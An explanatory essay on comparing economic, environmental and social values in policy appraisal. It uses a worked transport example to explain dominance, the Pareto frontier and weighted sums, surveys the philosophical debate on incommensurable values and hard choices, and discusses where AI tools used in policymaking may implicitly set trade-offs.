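# Comparing social, environmental and economic values in AI-assisted policy choice without a single score

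## What does a government compare when it weighs unlike values?

Policy appraisal means comparing possible public policies before a government commits to one. *The Green Book (2026)*, HM Treasury's appraisal guidance for the British government, describes it as an assessment of the costs, benefits and risks of different ways to reach the government's objectives. The guidance does not set those objectives or determine the decision.

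Most policies serve several objectives at once, which makes them hard to appraise. A railway may cut emissions and help people without cars reach jobs, while a road built with the same money may raise incomes more. Pounds, tonnes of carbon dioxide and households are different units, and no physical fact converts one into another. Decision analysts have worked on methods for such comparisons since the 1960s. In the last two years, officials have also begun to try out AI systems that search for evidence, estimate effects and draft proposals. A system that does any of these tasks may settle part of the trade-off in the process.

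### Four transport policies

Suppose a region has to pick one of four transport policies. Its analysts have estimated the effects of each policy and scored it from 0 to 100 on economy, environment and social benefit. One economic point stands for 1 million pounds of yearly income, one environmental point for 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide avoided a year, and one social point for 100 low-income households brought within reach of work.

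| Option | Economy | Environment | Social benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: road widening | 90 | 10 | 40 |
| B: rail line | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| C: bus network | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| D: small road scheme | 45 | 35 | 20 |

The policies are called options, and the three respects in which the analysts judge them are called criteria. A performance table shows each option's result on each criterion, before any results are combined. The entries can take different forms. The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), for years the main British manual on these methods, introduces the idea with a consumer magazine's comparison of seven toasters, which gives prices in pounds, marks a reheat setting with a tick, and rates evenness of toasting with stars.

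The shared range of 0 to 100 can mislead by making the region's three columns look more alike than toaster prices and stars. A score of 50 means 50 million pounds a year for the economy and 5,000 households for social benefit, and the scores match only because the analysts chose those sizes for a point. If they had let one environmental point stand for 2,000 tonnes, the same rail line would score 40 instead of 80.

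### What the table can settle

The bus network (C) brings in 5 million pounds more a year than the small road scheme (D), avoids 5,000 more tonnes of carbon dioxide and connects 2,500 more households. People who care only about incomes should prefer the buses, and so should people who care only about the climate. C dominates D, which means that it equals or beats D on every criterion and beats it on at least one.

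To use dominance, people only have to agree on which direction is better in each column. They don't need to decide how much a tonne matters relative to a household. The size of a point makes no difference either, because rescaling a column doesn't change its order.

In no other pair in the table does one option dominate the other. The road widening (A) has by far the highest income and the lowest environmental result. The rail line (B) leads on environment and social benefit and comes last on income. The bus network (C) is second on every criterion, but it beats A on environment and social benefit, and B on income. So A, B and C make up the Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option dominates.

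A policy can be on the frontier and still be a poor choice. An imaginary fifth policy with scores of 91, 0 and 0 would also be on the frontier, and dominance could not rule it out, because no other policy reaches 91 for economy. Few people would want it, though, since choosing it over the road widening would mean giving up 10,000 tonnes and 4,000 households for an extra million pounds.

Whether D is dominated also depends on which criteria the analysts include. The Department for Communities and Local Government advises officials who find a dominated option to ask whether it has some advantage that the criteria miss. The usual one is lower cost. In a worked example from the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British civil servants, two of six plans for a crisis response centre are dominated, but the guide warns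 that dropping them would be premature because the criteria leave out cost. D is a small road scheme, and if it cost a fifth as much as the bus network, adding cost as a criterion would put it back on the frontier. Ties aside, a new criterion can return an option to the frontier but can never remove one, so with a long enough list of criteria, dominance rules out almost nothing. The region keeps to its three criteria, so it drops D.

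### What the table leaves open

Two officials can agree on every figure and still disagree about whether to widen the road or build the rail line. Choosing B over A means giving up 70 million pounds of yearly income for 70,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 1,000 households. A better traffic model would not settle whether that is a good exchange. Some philosophers doubt that every such pair can be ranked, because the values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common unit can express amounts of both.

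British guidance accepts part of this. The Department for Communities and Local Government treats the choice as a separate stage after the analysis. It reasons that no technique can include every judgement a decision needs, such as those about political impact or who ends up with the income. According to the University of Birmingham's *The Green Book 2026 Update* (2026), the Treasury now stresses more strongly that departments should not simply pick the project with the highest benefit-cost ratio (benefits in money divided by costs in money). Unpriced effects, risks and the distribution of gains also count.

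There are four main ways to go on from the frontier:

- A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight, the rate at which points on one criterion are exchanged for points on another, and adds the results.
- Money valuation puts a price on each tonne and each household, so that they can join the income figure in pounds.
- Some multi-criteria methods restrict compensation, which is letting a gain on one criterion make up for a loss on another; they may set a floor that every option has to reach, or rank pairs of options by how many criteria favour each and block a winner that loses too badly on any one.
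- Explicit pluralism keeps the columns apart up to the decision, and the decision-maker then gives reasons for the trade-off.

Civil servants already use different methods at different stages of an appraisal. Under a 2024 supplement to the Green Book, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, analysts may use weights and scores when no option dominates, but only to shorten a long list. They must use cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis for the shortlist.

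### Four jobs for an AI system

An AI system can contribute to this process at four points. It can find evidence and estimate effects to fill the cells of the performance table, generate options to add as rows, supply weights, and recommend an option.

In human appraisal, some of these jobs are deliberately given to different people. In the Government Analysis Function's scheme, subject matter experts advise on how each option performs without including their own preferences, and a separate group of "decision stakeholders" provides the preferences used to set the weights. One person may hold both roles, but analysts are supposed to know which role that person is in. A language model can switch between the roles within a paragraph, and nothing in a chat window marks the switch.

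#### Evidence and effects

Most of the tools that governments have tried so far belong here. Policy Atlas, built by the British innovation foundation Nesta, is the best documented. An official types in a question, and the tool searches OpenAlex, an index of more than 250 million research publications, and Overton, which holds about 18 million government and think-tank documents. Language models then screen what comes back and list the interventions that others have tried, with their reported outcomes. The early version that Nesta's *Using AI to generate policy blueprints* describes also rated each intervention from one to five for evidence strength and for likely impact. (The impact scale ran from "speculative claims" to "strong causal evidence", so it seems to have measured confidence more than size.)

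*What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) reports on pilots in which 40 people at the health department and 10 at the Cabinet Office tried the tool on live policy questions. One research officer found that the tool saved a great deal of time finding evidence, but that understanding and weighing it took as long as before. This is one user's account, in research by the tool's own makers, but it is consistent with what the tool does.

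Other AI systems do related work. A prototype in the Department for Business and Trade's *Transforming rapid evidence assessments with artificial intelligence* (2025) suggests themes, a structure and papers for a quick evidence review. The OECD's *AI in policy evaluation* cites machine learning that predicts what would have happened without a policy when no control group exists, as with Britain's carbon tax on fossil-fuelled power plants. At a seminar for municipalities on 9 November 2026, Alan Fortuny Sicart of the software company leonardo.impact showed a tool called ORB. Its web agents look for comparable projects in other cities, standardise the data and return a range for the expected impact with a quality score. This account comes from an automatic summary of the talk in Doughnut Economics Action Lab's *Can AI-based tools help evaluate policy impacts?*. Of these systems, ORB most resembles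 what the region's analysts did when they filled in their table.

Much of this is fact-finding, but somebody has to decide what counts as good evidence. Policy Atlas first had a language model give each document up to five stars, but its developers dropped the approach because the ratings were inconsistent and users could not tell how the tool had reached them. The tool now sorts documents into types, ranked from systematic reviews at the top to expert opinion at the bottom, and applies fixed rules such as a penalty for small samples in causal studies. Policy Atlas's *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* concedes that this order "reflects a particular evidence-based worldview", and that in adult social care, for example, a small study of how people experienced a service may be what an official needs. If the region's income figures come from large statistical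 studies and its knowledge of how poor households travel comes from interviews, this kind of ranking will make the evidence in the economy column look stronger than the evidence in the social column.

Estimates also depend on definitions. In *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities*, Moro (2026) measured the effects of transport policies in Boston and New York in two ways: by how near people were to the scheme, and by whether their daily movements connected them to it. The distance measure showed no effect or a negative one. The movement measure showed that Boston's free fares raised overall activity by about 16 percent, with larger effects in lower-income communities. New York's congestion charge seemed to reduce activity in Manhattan when measured by distance, but only shifted it away from shops and groceries when measured by movement. Moro argues that movement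 is the right measure, so this is a technical dispute in which one answer is better than the other. An official unaware of it could reject a policy that mostly benefited the people the social column is meant to cover.

#### Options

Several of the officials whom Policy Atlas and Kanders interviewed wanted help earlier, in drawing up the long list of options. A former deputy director at the Cabinet Office complained of "the parochial nature of UK policy" and hoped that AI would bring in ideas from abroad. The case for this use is strong, because adding an option takes little work and an option nobody thought of cannot be chosen. Deciding when to stop searching takes judgement, because the list limits what gets debated. If the region's list had held only A and D, the argument would have been about which road to build.

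The American research organisation RAND had a language model draft a strategy against violent crime, in an experiment described in *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025). The model then played virtual stakeholders, who assessed the draft against their main concerns and proposed changes. It kept the changes that met the requirements better overall, then repeated the cycle. RAND found the result more detailed and closer to the evidence than a strategy generated from a single request, but presents such drafts only as a starting point for discussion among people.

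#### Weights and recommendations

The RAND procedure can introduce weights that nobody asked for. A change that pleases every virtual stakeholder needs no weighing. When a change pleases one stakeholder and upsets another, deciding whether "overall" satisfaction has risen or fallen requires a rule for weighing one against the other, and here the language model applies that rule. RAND's *The Well-Tempered AI Assistant for Policy Processes* (2025) describes prompts that "approximately optimize" policy outputs, which requires an objective to optimise.

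An AI tool can add missing voices to a discussion without weighing the values itself. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, built a tool that transcribes a discussion as it happens and simulates what relevant but absent people might contribute. They tried it in a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability, where participants and facilitators found that it started new discussions. The students did the weighing, but someone or something still had to decide who was absent and relevant.

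Weights are the most obvious value judgement, and small adjustments to them can change which option wins. The Treasury supplement *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* gives an example in which four criteria have weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15 percent, and one option wins by 85 points to 78.5. With weights of 20, 60, 10 and 10 percent, the same option loses by 82.5 to 83.

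A recommendation involves the same kind of judgement even when it states no weights. A system that recommends the rail line over the road widening has put 70,000 tonnes and 1,000 households ahead of 70 million pounds a year, even if it doesn't mention the trade-off. The Department for Communities and Local Government notes that nearly all decisions imply some weighting, possibly an inconsistent one, and names dominance as a limited exception. An AI system could therefore tell the region to drop D, because it is dominated, without taking a side between income and climate, but it could not choose among A, B and C that way. Experiments are needed to find out which trade-offs language models make in such cases.

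### Who chooses the columns?

The choice of criteria comes before all four jobs, and it is easy to overlook because it looks like an administrative step. Suppose a model reads the region's public consultation and proposes five criteria: income, jobs, productivity, carbon and access to work. Three of the five measure the economy, so a road that does well economically does well on most of the criteria, even though nobody has argued that the economy matters most.

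*AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes an experiment in which Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle at Cambridge analysed the same 63 United Nations documents on AI in four ways. A script that sent each document to a language model returned 57 overlapping themes, which the researchers merged into nine using their own criteria. A chat-based workflow led to 12 themes and a statistical topic model to 14. The same broad subjects turned up each time, but the researchers found no technical test for which method to use. They concluded that whoever writes the merging criteria "decides which themes exist".

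The measure behind a criterion can matter as much as its name. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, recalls the British probation reform of 2014, which paid private companies by results. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22 percent. A table column headed "reoffending" could have shown a modest success or a clear failure, depending on which figure was used. Gilbert also doubts that people handle such choices well unaided, and describes policies written overnight in Downing Street by "four blokes from the same school".

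The criteria in the columns depend on whose objectives they represent. Experts, ministers, the general public and the people who live beside the new road may each want a different list. The Department for Communities and Local Government raises this problem without solving it, and asks only that analysts deal with it explicitly. An analyst who asks a language model for "suitable criteria" and pastes in the answer does not do this, because the list doesn't state whose objectives it represents.

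## Can options that serve different values be ranked at all?

The region's officials can accept every figure in the table and still not know whether the road widening (A) or the rail line (B) is better. A weighted sum or a set of prices would rank one above the other, but that doesn't show that the higher-ranked option was better before anyone chose the weights or prices. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1980s about whether such pairs have an order at all.

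### Three separate claims

Officials who find A and B impossible to rank may say that the values are "just too different". They could mean any of these claims:

- *Pluralism*: there are several basic values, so that clean air, say, matters in its own right and not only as a means to something else. Monists hold that there is only one. A monist might think that income, clean air and access to work all matter only because they make people's lives go better.
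- *Incommensurability*: the values have no common unit.
- *Incomplete ranking*: for some pairs of options, neither is better and the two are not equal either. Choosing between two such options is a hard choice.

A pluralist can still rank many pairs of options. The bus network (C) beats the small road scheme (D) on every criterion, so it ranks higher however many basic values there are. Some pairs are easy to rank even when neither option wins on every criterion. A pluralist with no idea what a tonne is worth can still call the imaginary policy with scores of 91, 0 and 0 worse than A. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives a starker example, in which preventing the Holocaust is clearly better than having a piece of cake, even though each offers something the other lacks.

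A complete ranking doesn't need an exchange rate. If the regional council held that any cut in emissions, however small, outweighs any amount of income or access, it would rank the four policies B, C, D, A without pricing a tonne of emissions. The philosopher James Griffin called this relation "trumping", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. Few people would accept it in transport policy, because cutting a single tonne would outweigh every job in the region, but the rule is coherent and ranks any two policies unless they cut emissions equally.

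Monism, for its part, doesn't guarantee a complete ranking. Someone who thinks that only well-being matters still has to compare longer lives with better ones, as Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), point out. John Stuart Mill thought that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount, and the philosopher Ruth Chang has used Mill's view to suggest that a single value could leave some options unranked. (Whether Mill was really a monist is itself open to doubt.)

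Authors use "incommensurable" of both values and options, which makes the debate harder to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy called values incommensurable and options incomparable until Andersson and Hsieh (2025) revised the entry, which now calls the options themselves incommensurable. Joseph Raz, whose work in the 1980s set off much of the current debate, used both words for the same thing, while Chang distinguishes them. Wang insists that incommensurability holds between options and not between objectives. It is safer to reserve "incommensurable" for values and to speak of a hard choice when two options cannot readily be ranked.

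### The small improvement argument

The best-known argument for hard choices asks what would happen if one option got slightly better. Imagine that engineers find a way to raise the road's yearly income from 90 to 92 million pounds, with no effect on emissions or access. Call the improved road A+. The argument then runs:

1. A is not better than B, and B is not better than A.
2. A+ is better than A.
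3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equal, and neither is better.

If two parcels weigh exactly the same, anything heavier than one is also heavier than the other. In the same way, if A and B were exactly equal, anything better than A would be better than B. A+ is better than A, so it would also be better than B, which contradicts the premise that it isn't. So if officials can't decide between the road and the railway, and an extra 2 million pounds doesn't settle the choice, they are not treating the two as equal.

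It is hard to deny that A+ is better than A, because A+ dominates A. Anyone who disagrees would have to point to something the table omits, such as noise from extra lorries, and then the change from A to A+ would no longer be a pure improvement.

The argument that A+ does not beat B works only if the improvement is small compared with what is at stake. Two million pounds is less than 3 percent of the income gap between the road and the railway, but if the road earned 500 million pounds a year, many people would give up on the railway. Herlitz (2025), in *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability*, asks the same kind of question about health. Suppose that curing some large number of headaches is neither better nor worse than saving a life. Would curing the headaches and saving a dollar be better? Most people would find it absurd for the dollar to settle the matter. This intuition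 is not a proof, but anyone who rejects it has to believe in a very exact tipping point.

The argument depends most on the claim that neither A nor B is better, which is also the easiest claim to attack. Anyone with a formula for combining the scores can reject it. If every point counts the same, the road scores 140, the improved road 142 and the railway 150, so the railway was better even before the road was improved. But anyone who uses this formula has to defend it to officials who accept every figure in the table and still don't accept that a point of income matters exactly as much as a point of environment.

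### Are we only ignorant of which is better?

A more modest objection, which needs no formula, is that the officials know only that they cannot tell which policy is better. The railway may be better by a margin too small for anyone to detect. An extra 2 million pounds for the road would leave them just as unsure, exactly as in the small improvement argument. Philosophers called epistemicists think that one of the usual relations (better, worse or equal) always holds, and that hard choices are hard only because we don't know which.

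The usual reply is that more information wouldn't help. Wang illustrates this with a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in wartime France, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with a mother who needed him. Wang argues that the choice would have remained hard even if the student could have predicted exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer. The region's officials are in a similar position, since they already agree on the effects.

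This reply works if the missing knowledge is about effects, but an epistemicist can answer that it is about value, such as how much a tonne of carbon dioxide matters compared with a household's access to work. Chang, in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's book, finds this kind of ignorance implausible too. She doubts that for every pair of very different careers there is a precise truth about whether one more dollar of salary would make one of them better. Her doubt is reasonable but doesn't refute epistemicism, which remains a minority view. Choosers who accept it should keep looking for reasons that favour one option. If they run out of time, they should presumably take the option that seems more likely to be better, as they would under any other uncertainty.

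According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers deny that there are hard choices because they think the logic of comparatives requires that, of any two things, one is at least as tall, heavy or good as the other. This is convincing for height, but less so for words that combine several dimensions, such as "bulky". Chang asks whether a bicycle is bulkier than a long plank, and it isn't obvious that grammar guarantees an answer.

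### Does every choice reveal an exchange rate?

Economists may object that the region will eventually build something, and that its choice will show what it values. If it picks the railway over the road, it gives up 70 million pounds a year for 70,000 tonnes and 1,000 households. Leaving the households aside, that is 1,000 pounds a tonne. On this view, the region already had an exchange rate between pounds and tonnes, even if its officials described the choice as hard.

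The arithmetic is right, but it gives only a lower limit on the rate. The region has acted as if a tonne were worth at least 1,000 pounds, which is consistent with a rate of 1,001 pounds or 10,000. Further decisions could narrow the range if they agree with one another. Suppose a year later the region picks a road earning 40 million pounds a year over a tram that would have avoided 50,000 tonnes, with no difference in access. It has now acted as if a tonne were worth at most 800 pounds. Either its values changed, or neither decision came from a fixed rate.

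The reasoning is also circular. Wang describes a shopper who buys 3 apples and 4 oranges when 5 apples and 2 oranges were just as affordable. Under revealed preference theory, which infers preferences from purchases, this means the shopper preferred the first bundle. But the theory assumes that people's preferences are complete, so it doesn't allow for a shopper who had no preference and simply picked one. It therefore can't be used to prove that everyone has a complete ranking. Similarly, an observer could calculate an implied price of carbon from the region's choice between the road and the railway even if the region had made that choice by tossing a coin.

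Implied prices are still worth calculating. A government that pays 1,000 pounds to avoid a tonne of emissions in one place but refuses to pay 800 in another could avoid more emissions for the same money. It should have to explain why it didn't, even if it never had a hidden price per tonne.

### What relation holds between the road and the railway?

Some philosophers accept the small improvement argument, or at least agree that ignorance doesn't fully explain why A and B are hard to rank. They still disagree about how A and B are related and what a chooser should do.

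#### Incomparability

Raz thinks that two such options are incomparable, meaning that no comparison holds between them overall. His example is a person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. There are good reasons for each career, and he thinks the person would be justified in acting on either set. On this account, the region may build either the road or the railway, and there is no further philosophical advice on which to choose.

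Raz also thinks that refusing to compare can be part of valuing something. People tend to be indignant when offered money to leave their spouse for a month, and Raz argues that someone who treated the offer as a matter of price would be incapable of the kind of companionship spouses have. Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on social conventions. Even if Raz is right, his argument is of little use to the region, since hardly anyone thinks that weighing a tonne of carbon dioxide against income is a betrayal.

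#### Parity

Chang believes that the road and the railway are comparable after all. If the road's income were lowered from 90 million pounds to 20 million in steps of 2 million, the railway would match it on income and beat it on the other two criteria. The railway would then be plainly better, so the two would be comparable. Chang holds that between very different things, such a small change in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. Applying this to each of the 35 steps back up to 90 million, she concludes that the original road is comparable with the railway too. If the original road is neither better nor worse than the railway, and the two are not equally good, they must stand in a fourth relation, which Chang calls being "on a par".

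Critics, including the philosopher Luke Elson, suspect that Chang's argument is a version of the heap puzzle. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, yet removing enough grains leaves only one. Each of Chang's steps may look just as harmless, but the options may still stop being comparable at some point in the sequence.

In her chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's book, Chang allows two responses when options are on a par. Choosers can commit to one option, which gives them a new reason to favour it, or they can "drift" into one, acting on reasons they already had without committing. She has in mind individuals, who can commit to a career or a friendship. A region has no single will, so somebody would have to commit on behalf of people who may want the other option. Andersson and Herlitz describe a more political version of the idea, in which it can be up to a society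 to choose between two policies when a principle such as religious freedom doesn't decide between them.

#### Vagueness

John Broome, in another chapter of the same book, argues that vagueness explains hard choices without a fourth relation. He compares a reddish orange with a range of colours running from pure red to bluish purple. Colours near pure red are definitely redder than the orange, those near bluish purple are definitely not, and in between are borderline cases. "Better" has borderline cases too. One way to analyse them is to consider every acceptable way of making the word precise, called a "sharpening", and to count a statement as definitely true if it holds on all of them. C is definitely better than D because it is better on every sharpening, but A is better than B on some and worse on others.

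Broome used to base this view on a general principle about comparatives. According to the principle, if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y fails to be better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. Broome now accepts a counterexample from Elson, in which a traveller prefers large countries to countries that aren't large and doesn't otherwise care about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. The principle implies that France is definitely a better destination for the traveller than Ireland, but that would be true only if France were definitely large.

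Chang has a different objection, which is that agreeing on a definition settles vague cases but not hard comparisons. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, people can settle the matter by agreeing on how to use the word. If a minister decreed that "better transport policy" means the one that avoids more carbon, opponents would still ask whether the railway was worth 70 million pounds a year. People who think these comparisons are vague attribute the remaining doubt to the high stakes, or to knowing that others would decide differently. Chang replies that the doubt remains even when little is at stake, as when a teacher has to say which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful.

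For a single decision, the vagueness account is about as permissive as Raz's, since neither the road nor the railway is definitely the wrong choice. Unlike Raz's account, it allows degrees, so the closer the railway comes to being definitely better, the less acceptable it is to build the road.

#### Several permissible orderings

Wlodek Rabinowicz defines one option as better than another if everyone ought to prefer it, and two options as on a par if it is permissible to prefer either. A councillor who ranks the road first and a colleague who ranks the railway first may then both be reasonable. Each may act on their own ranking, as long as it is permissible and consistent.

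Hájek and Rabinowicz (2022), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, treat commensurability as a matter of degree. The larger the share of permissible orderings that put the railway above the road, the closer the railway comes to being better. If nine out of ten did, it would be almost better. Raising the road's income to 92 million pounds could shift one ordering without changing the overall verdict. This fits the feeling that an extra 2 million pounds matters even when it doesn't settle the choice. But somebody has to decide which orderings are permissible and whether to count them equally.

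Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, call these degrees a step forward but dispute one use of them. Hájek and Rabinowicz hoped to use them to avoid the "repugnant conclusion", that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Arrhenius and Stefánsson argue that the degrees can do this only with serious drawbacks. Their criticism concerns populations of different sizes and doesn't apply to comparing two transport policies for the same region.

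### Can someone exploit an incomplete ranking?

If the region regards neither the road nor the railway as better, a developer may seem able to trick it out of money. Suppose the region holds a contract for the improved road, A+. The developer offers to swap it for the railway, and the region accepts because the railway is no worse. The developer then offers the original road, A, in exchange for the railway, and the region accepts again. Finally, the developer offers to swap A back for A+ for a fee of 1 million pounds. A+ earns 2 million pounds a year more than A, so the region pays, and ends up with the contract it started with and 1 million pounds less.

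Economists call such a series a money pump, and some conclude from it that a rational chooser must have a complete ranking. Andersson and Herlitz call this version of the argument weak. The region was permitted, but not required, to make the first two swaps.

Broome thinks the vagueness account explains what went wrong. On every sharpening of "better", either A+ beats the railway, in which case the first swap was a mistake, or the railway is at least as good as A+ and therefore beats A, in which case the second swap was. So the region definitely made a mistake, even if there is no answer to which swap it was. Chang, by contrast, imagines someone who turns down banking for interior design and later moves to the same banking job without its year-end bonus, and she sees no error, because people must be free to change direction at some cost. This is an attractive view of careers but a less attractive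 one of public bodies, because taxpayers pay for each change of mind.

Choosers can protect themselves in several ways, but each has difficulties. They can make a plan and stick to it, but it isn't clear why revising a plan should count as irrational. They can consider future offers before choosing, but this may rule out options that are no worse than any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports the argument that constant switching defeats the point of choosing, because a career needs sustained effort to succeed. The same applies to infrastructure, since a railway can't carry passengers if it is left half-built. The region could also remember that it once held A+ and refuse to end up with anything worse.

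All these defences work by linking one decision to the next, so the money pump gives choosers with incomplete rankings a reason to link their decisions. It isn't evidence of a hidden order between the road and the railway, because a region that ranked them by a single coin toss and stuck to the result would be just as safe from the developer.

Governments have a harder version of the problem, because different offices make the decisions. Herlitz imagines one decision-maker choosing between x and y, and another choosing between x+ and y, where x+ is the same as x but 10 dollars cheaper. Neither x nor x+ is better than, worse than or equal to y. If the first decision-maker picks x and the second picks y, each choice is justified, but if the first had picked y and the second x+, together they would have spent 10 dollars less for the same result. Over a thousand such pairs, the loss is 10,000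 dollars. Herlitz calls this value leakage and treats it as a failure of coordination, which can happen without a developer setting a trap.

### Strong and weak comparability in environmental decisions

Economists were arguing about common units long before the small improvement argument. *Weak comparability of values as a foundation for ecological economics* (Martinez-Alier, Munda and O'Neill, 1998) discusses an example that the philosopher Otto Neurath gave in 1919. Two factories make the same amount of the same product. One uses 200 workers and 100 tons of coal, the other 300 workers and 40 tons. In a market, prices show which is cheaper to run. Without market prices, a planner has to decide how much coal later generations will need, which depends on whether water or solar power will replace it and how much the planner fears that people will freeze. Neurath saw no way to reduce such plans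 to a single unit. His opponent Ludwig von Mises concluded that economic calculation is impossible without prices.

Martinez-Alier and colleagues reject the assumption that a rational choice requires a common measure. They distinguish four ideas, which look like this in the region's case:

| Idea | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong comparability | One comparative term ranks all options | "Better policy" puts A, B and C in order |
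| Strong commensurability | A common measure shows by how much options differ | B is worth 10 million pounds more than A |
| Weak commensurability | A common measure gives only the order | B is above A, by no stated amount |
| Weak comparability | No single term ranks everything, but people can still choose rationally by using judgement | A is the better investment, B the better climate measure |

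Strong comparability comes with one of the two kinds of commensurability. Martinez-Alier and colleagues think that environmental decisions allow only weak comparability. They support this with the philosopher Peter Geach's point that "good" has no definite meaning without a noun. A good economist is a person, but not necessarily a good person. When someone says that one place is better than another, the right response is to ask "a better what?", because a wetland, for example, may be a good habitat and a poor building site.

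Geach's point explains why a policy can be better under one description and worse under another. It doesn't show that the region's policies have no overall order, because the road and the railway are both transport policies, and "better transport policy for this region" supplies the noun that "better" needs. The small improvement argument gives a reason to doubt that this phrase ranks them, so the case for weak comparability needs that argument or one like it.

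Martinez-Alier and colleagues accept that a landscape can have an economic value, which surveys or visitors' travel costs may help to estimate, but they oppose deciding on that value alone. They also mention the Uwa people of Colombia, who declared their land sacred, and so not open to any trade, to keep oil companies out. But the argument for weak comparability requires only that values differ in type, not that any of them be sacred or outrank the rest.

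### What this means for measuring costs and benefits

Official appraisals often express benefits as a single number, and Herlitz argues that hard choices are a problem for all such numbers. His main example is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which health economists use to combine length and quality of life. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction. Suppose one treatment adds 10 years of life and raises quality of life by 0.2 for 8 years, which gives 10 + 1.6 = 11.6 QALYs. Another adds 8 years and raises quality by 0.5 for 8 years, which gives 8 + 4 = 12 QALYs, so it ranks higher by 0.4.

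But this result comes from adding two different benefits. The first treatment scores 10 years and 1.6, and the second scores 8 years and 4, so neither is ahead on both. If the two are a hard choice, the totals are misleading, because one number must be larger than, smaller than or equal to another. Better patient surveys could correct a wrong quality score, but a single number still couldn't represent a fourth possibility.

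Herlitz considers two responses and finds both problematic. Analysts can report the benefits separately, which still lets them reject a treatment that gives only 7 extra years and the same gain in quality as the second treatment. But value can then be lost over many decisions. Several options will also often remain acceptable, and prejudice may influence which one a decision-maker picks. Alternatively, analysts can keep the single number and make sure it matches every clear comparison, such as that paraplegia is worse than a headache. This prevents the loss of value, but many scales pass that test and rank the hard cases differently, and the choice among them is arbitrary.

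How much a single scale misrepresents a hard choice depends on why the choice is hard. Herlitz defines the problem broadly enough to include cases where we can't find out which option is better. In those cases a single scale could be right, even though nobody could confirm it. If "better" is vague, a scale makes it precise, and the analysts should admit that they picked one of several possible scales. The scale is false only if the options are on a par or incomparable, because it then shows one option as better or both as equal when neither is true.

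## What does a weighted sum assume?

If the region's council wants a single ranking of its policies, the simplest way to get one is to weight the three scores and add them up. For each option,

total = (economy weight × economy score) + (environment weight × environment score) + (social weight × social score).

The weights are zero or more and add up to 1. When each weight is one third, the rail line (B) comes first with 50.0 points, followed by the road widening (A) with 46.7, the bus network (C) with 45.0 and the small road scheme (D) with 33.3.

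B's lead over A is fragile. The road is 70 points ahead on economy, 70 behind on environment and 10 behind on social benefit, so it has the higher total exactly when

7 × (economy weight − environment weight) > social weight.

With equal weights, the left side is zero and the railway wins. If the council moves 2.4 percentage points of weight from environment to economy, the left side rises to 0.336, which exceeds the unchanged 0.333 on the right, and the road wins. Few councillors could say whether the weight they give the environment is 33.3 percent or 30.9 percent, and it isn't clear what either answer would mean.

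### Weights are exchange rates

A weight sets a rate of exchange between values, not a degree of concern. Under equal weights, one economic point, worth 1 million pounds a year, adds as much to the total as one environmental point, worth 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Equal weights therefore price a tonne at 1,000 pounds. They also value connecting a household to work at 10,000 pounds a year. A councillor who picks equal weights to avoid taking sides still sets both rates. Valuing outcomes directly in pounds sets weights of the same kind. After the shift of 2.4 points, a tonne is worth about 866 pounds and connecting a household about 9,330. People can argue about those figures in a way they can't about a weight of 30.9 percent.

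The rates also depend on the size of a point. If one environmental point stood for 2,000 tonnes, equal weights would price a tonne at 500 pounds, and the road would win with 45.0 points, ahead of the buses with 38.3 and the railway with 36.7. Neither the facts nor the weights would have changed. To restore the old ranking, the council would have to give environment twice the weight of each of the other criteria. In *Uses and Misuses of Multicriteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) in Environmental Decision Making*, Steele, Carmel and colleagues (2009) warned environmental agencies that, with the weights held constant, the ranking depends on the choice of scoring scales.

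So nobody can sensibly set a weight without knowing the scale it applies to. *Multiattribute value elicitation* (Morton, 2017), a guide to getting such numbers from people, calls questions like "how important is this criterion relative to that one?" meaningless, although people readily answer them. People can usefully say how much to pay for a safety feature that saves a stated number of lives, but not whether money or lives matter more. The Green Book supplement *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* gives the example of a family choosing a car. Safety may matter enormously to them, but if all the cars on their list are about equally safe, it should get a low weight because it hardly distinguishes the cars.

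### When does a total represent anyone's preferences?

A weighted sum is easy to calculate, but it is harder to tell when the resulting order matches what a person actually prefers. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa worked out practical procedures for answering this in their 1976 book, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, which the Department for Communities and Local Government treats as the breakthrough that made the theory usable. The underlying mathematics, called conjoint measurement, came from economists and psychologists in the early 1960s, according to Bouyssou and Pirlot.

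A weighted sum first requires preferences to be complete and free of cycles. If someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to chocolate and chocolate to tea, no set of scores can represent those preferences, because tea would have to score both higher and lower than chocolate. Completeness is harder for the region to meet, because officials who find A and B a hard choice have no ranking of the pair for a formula to represent.

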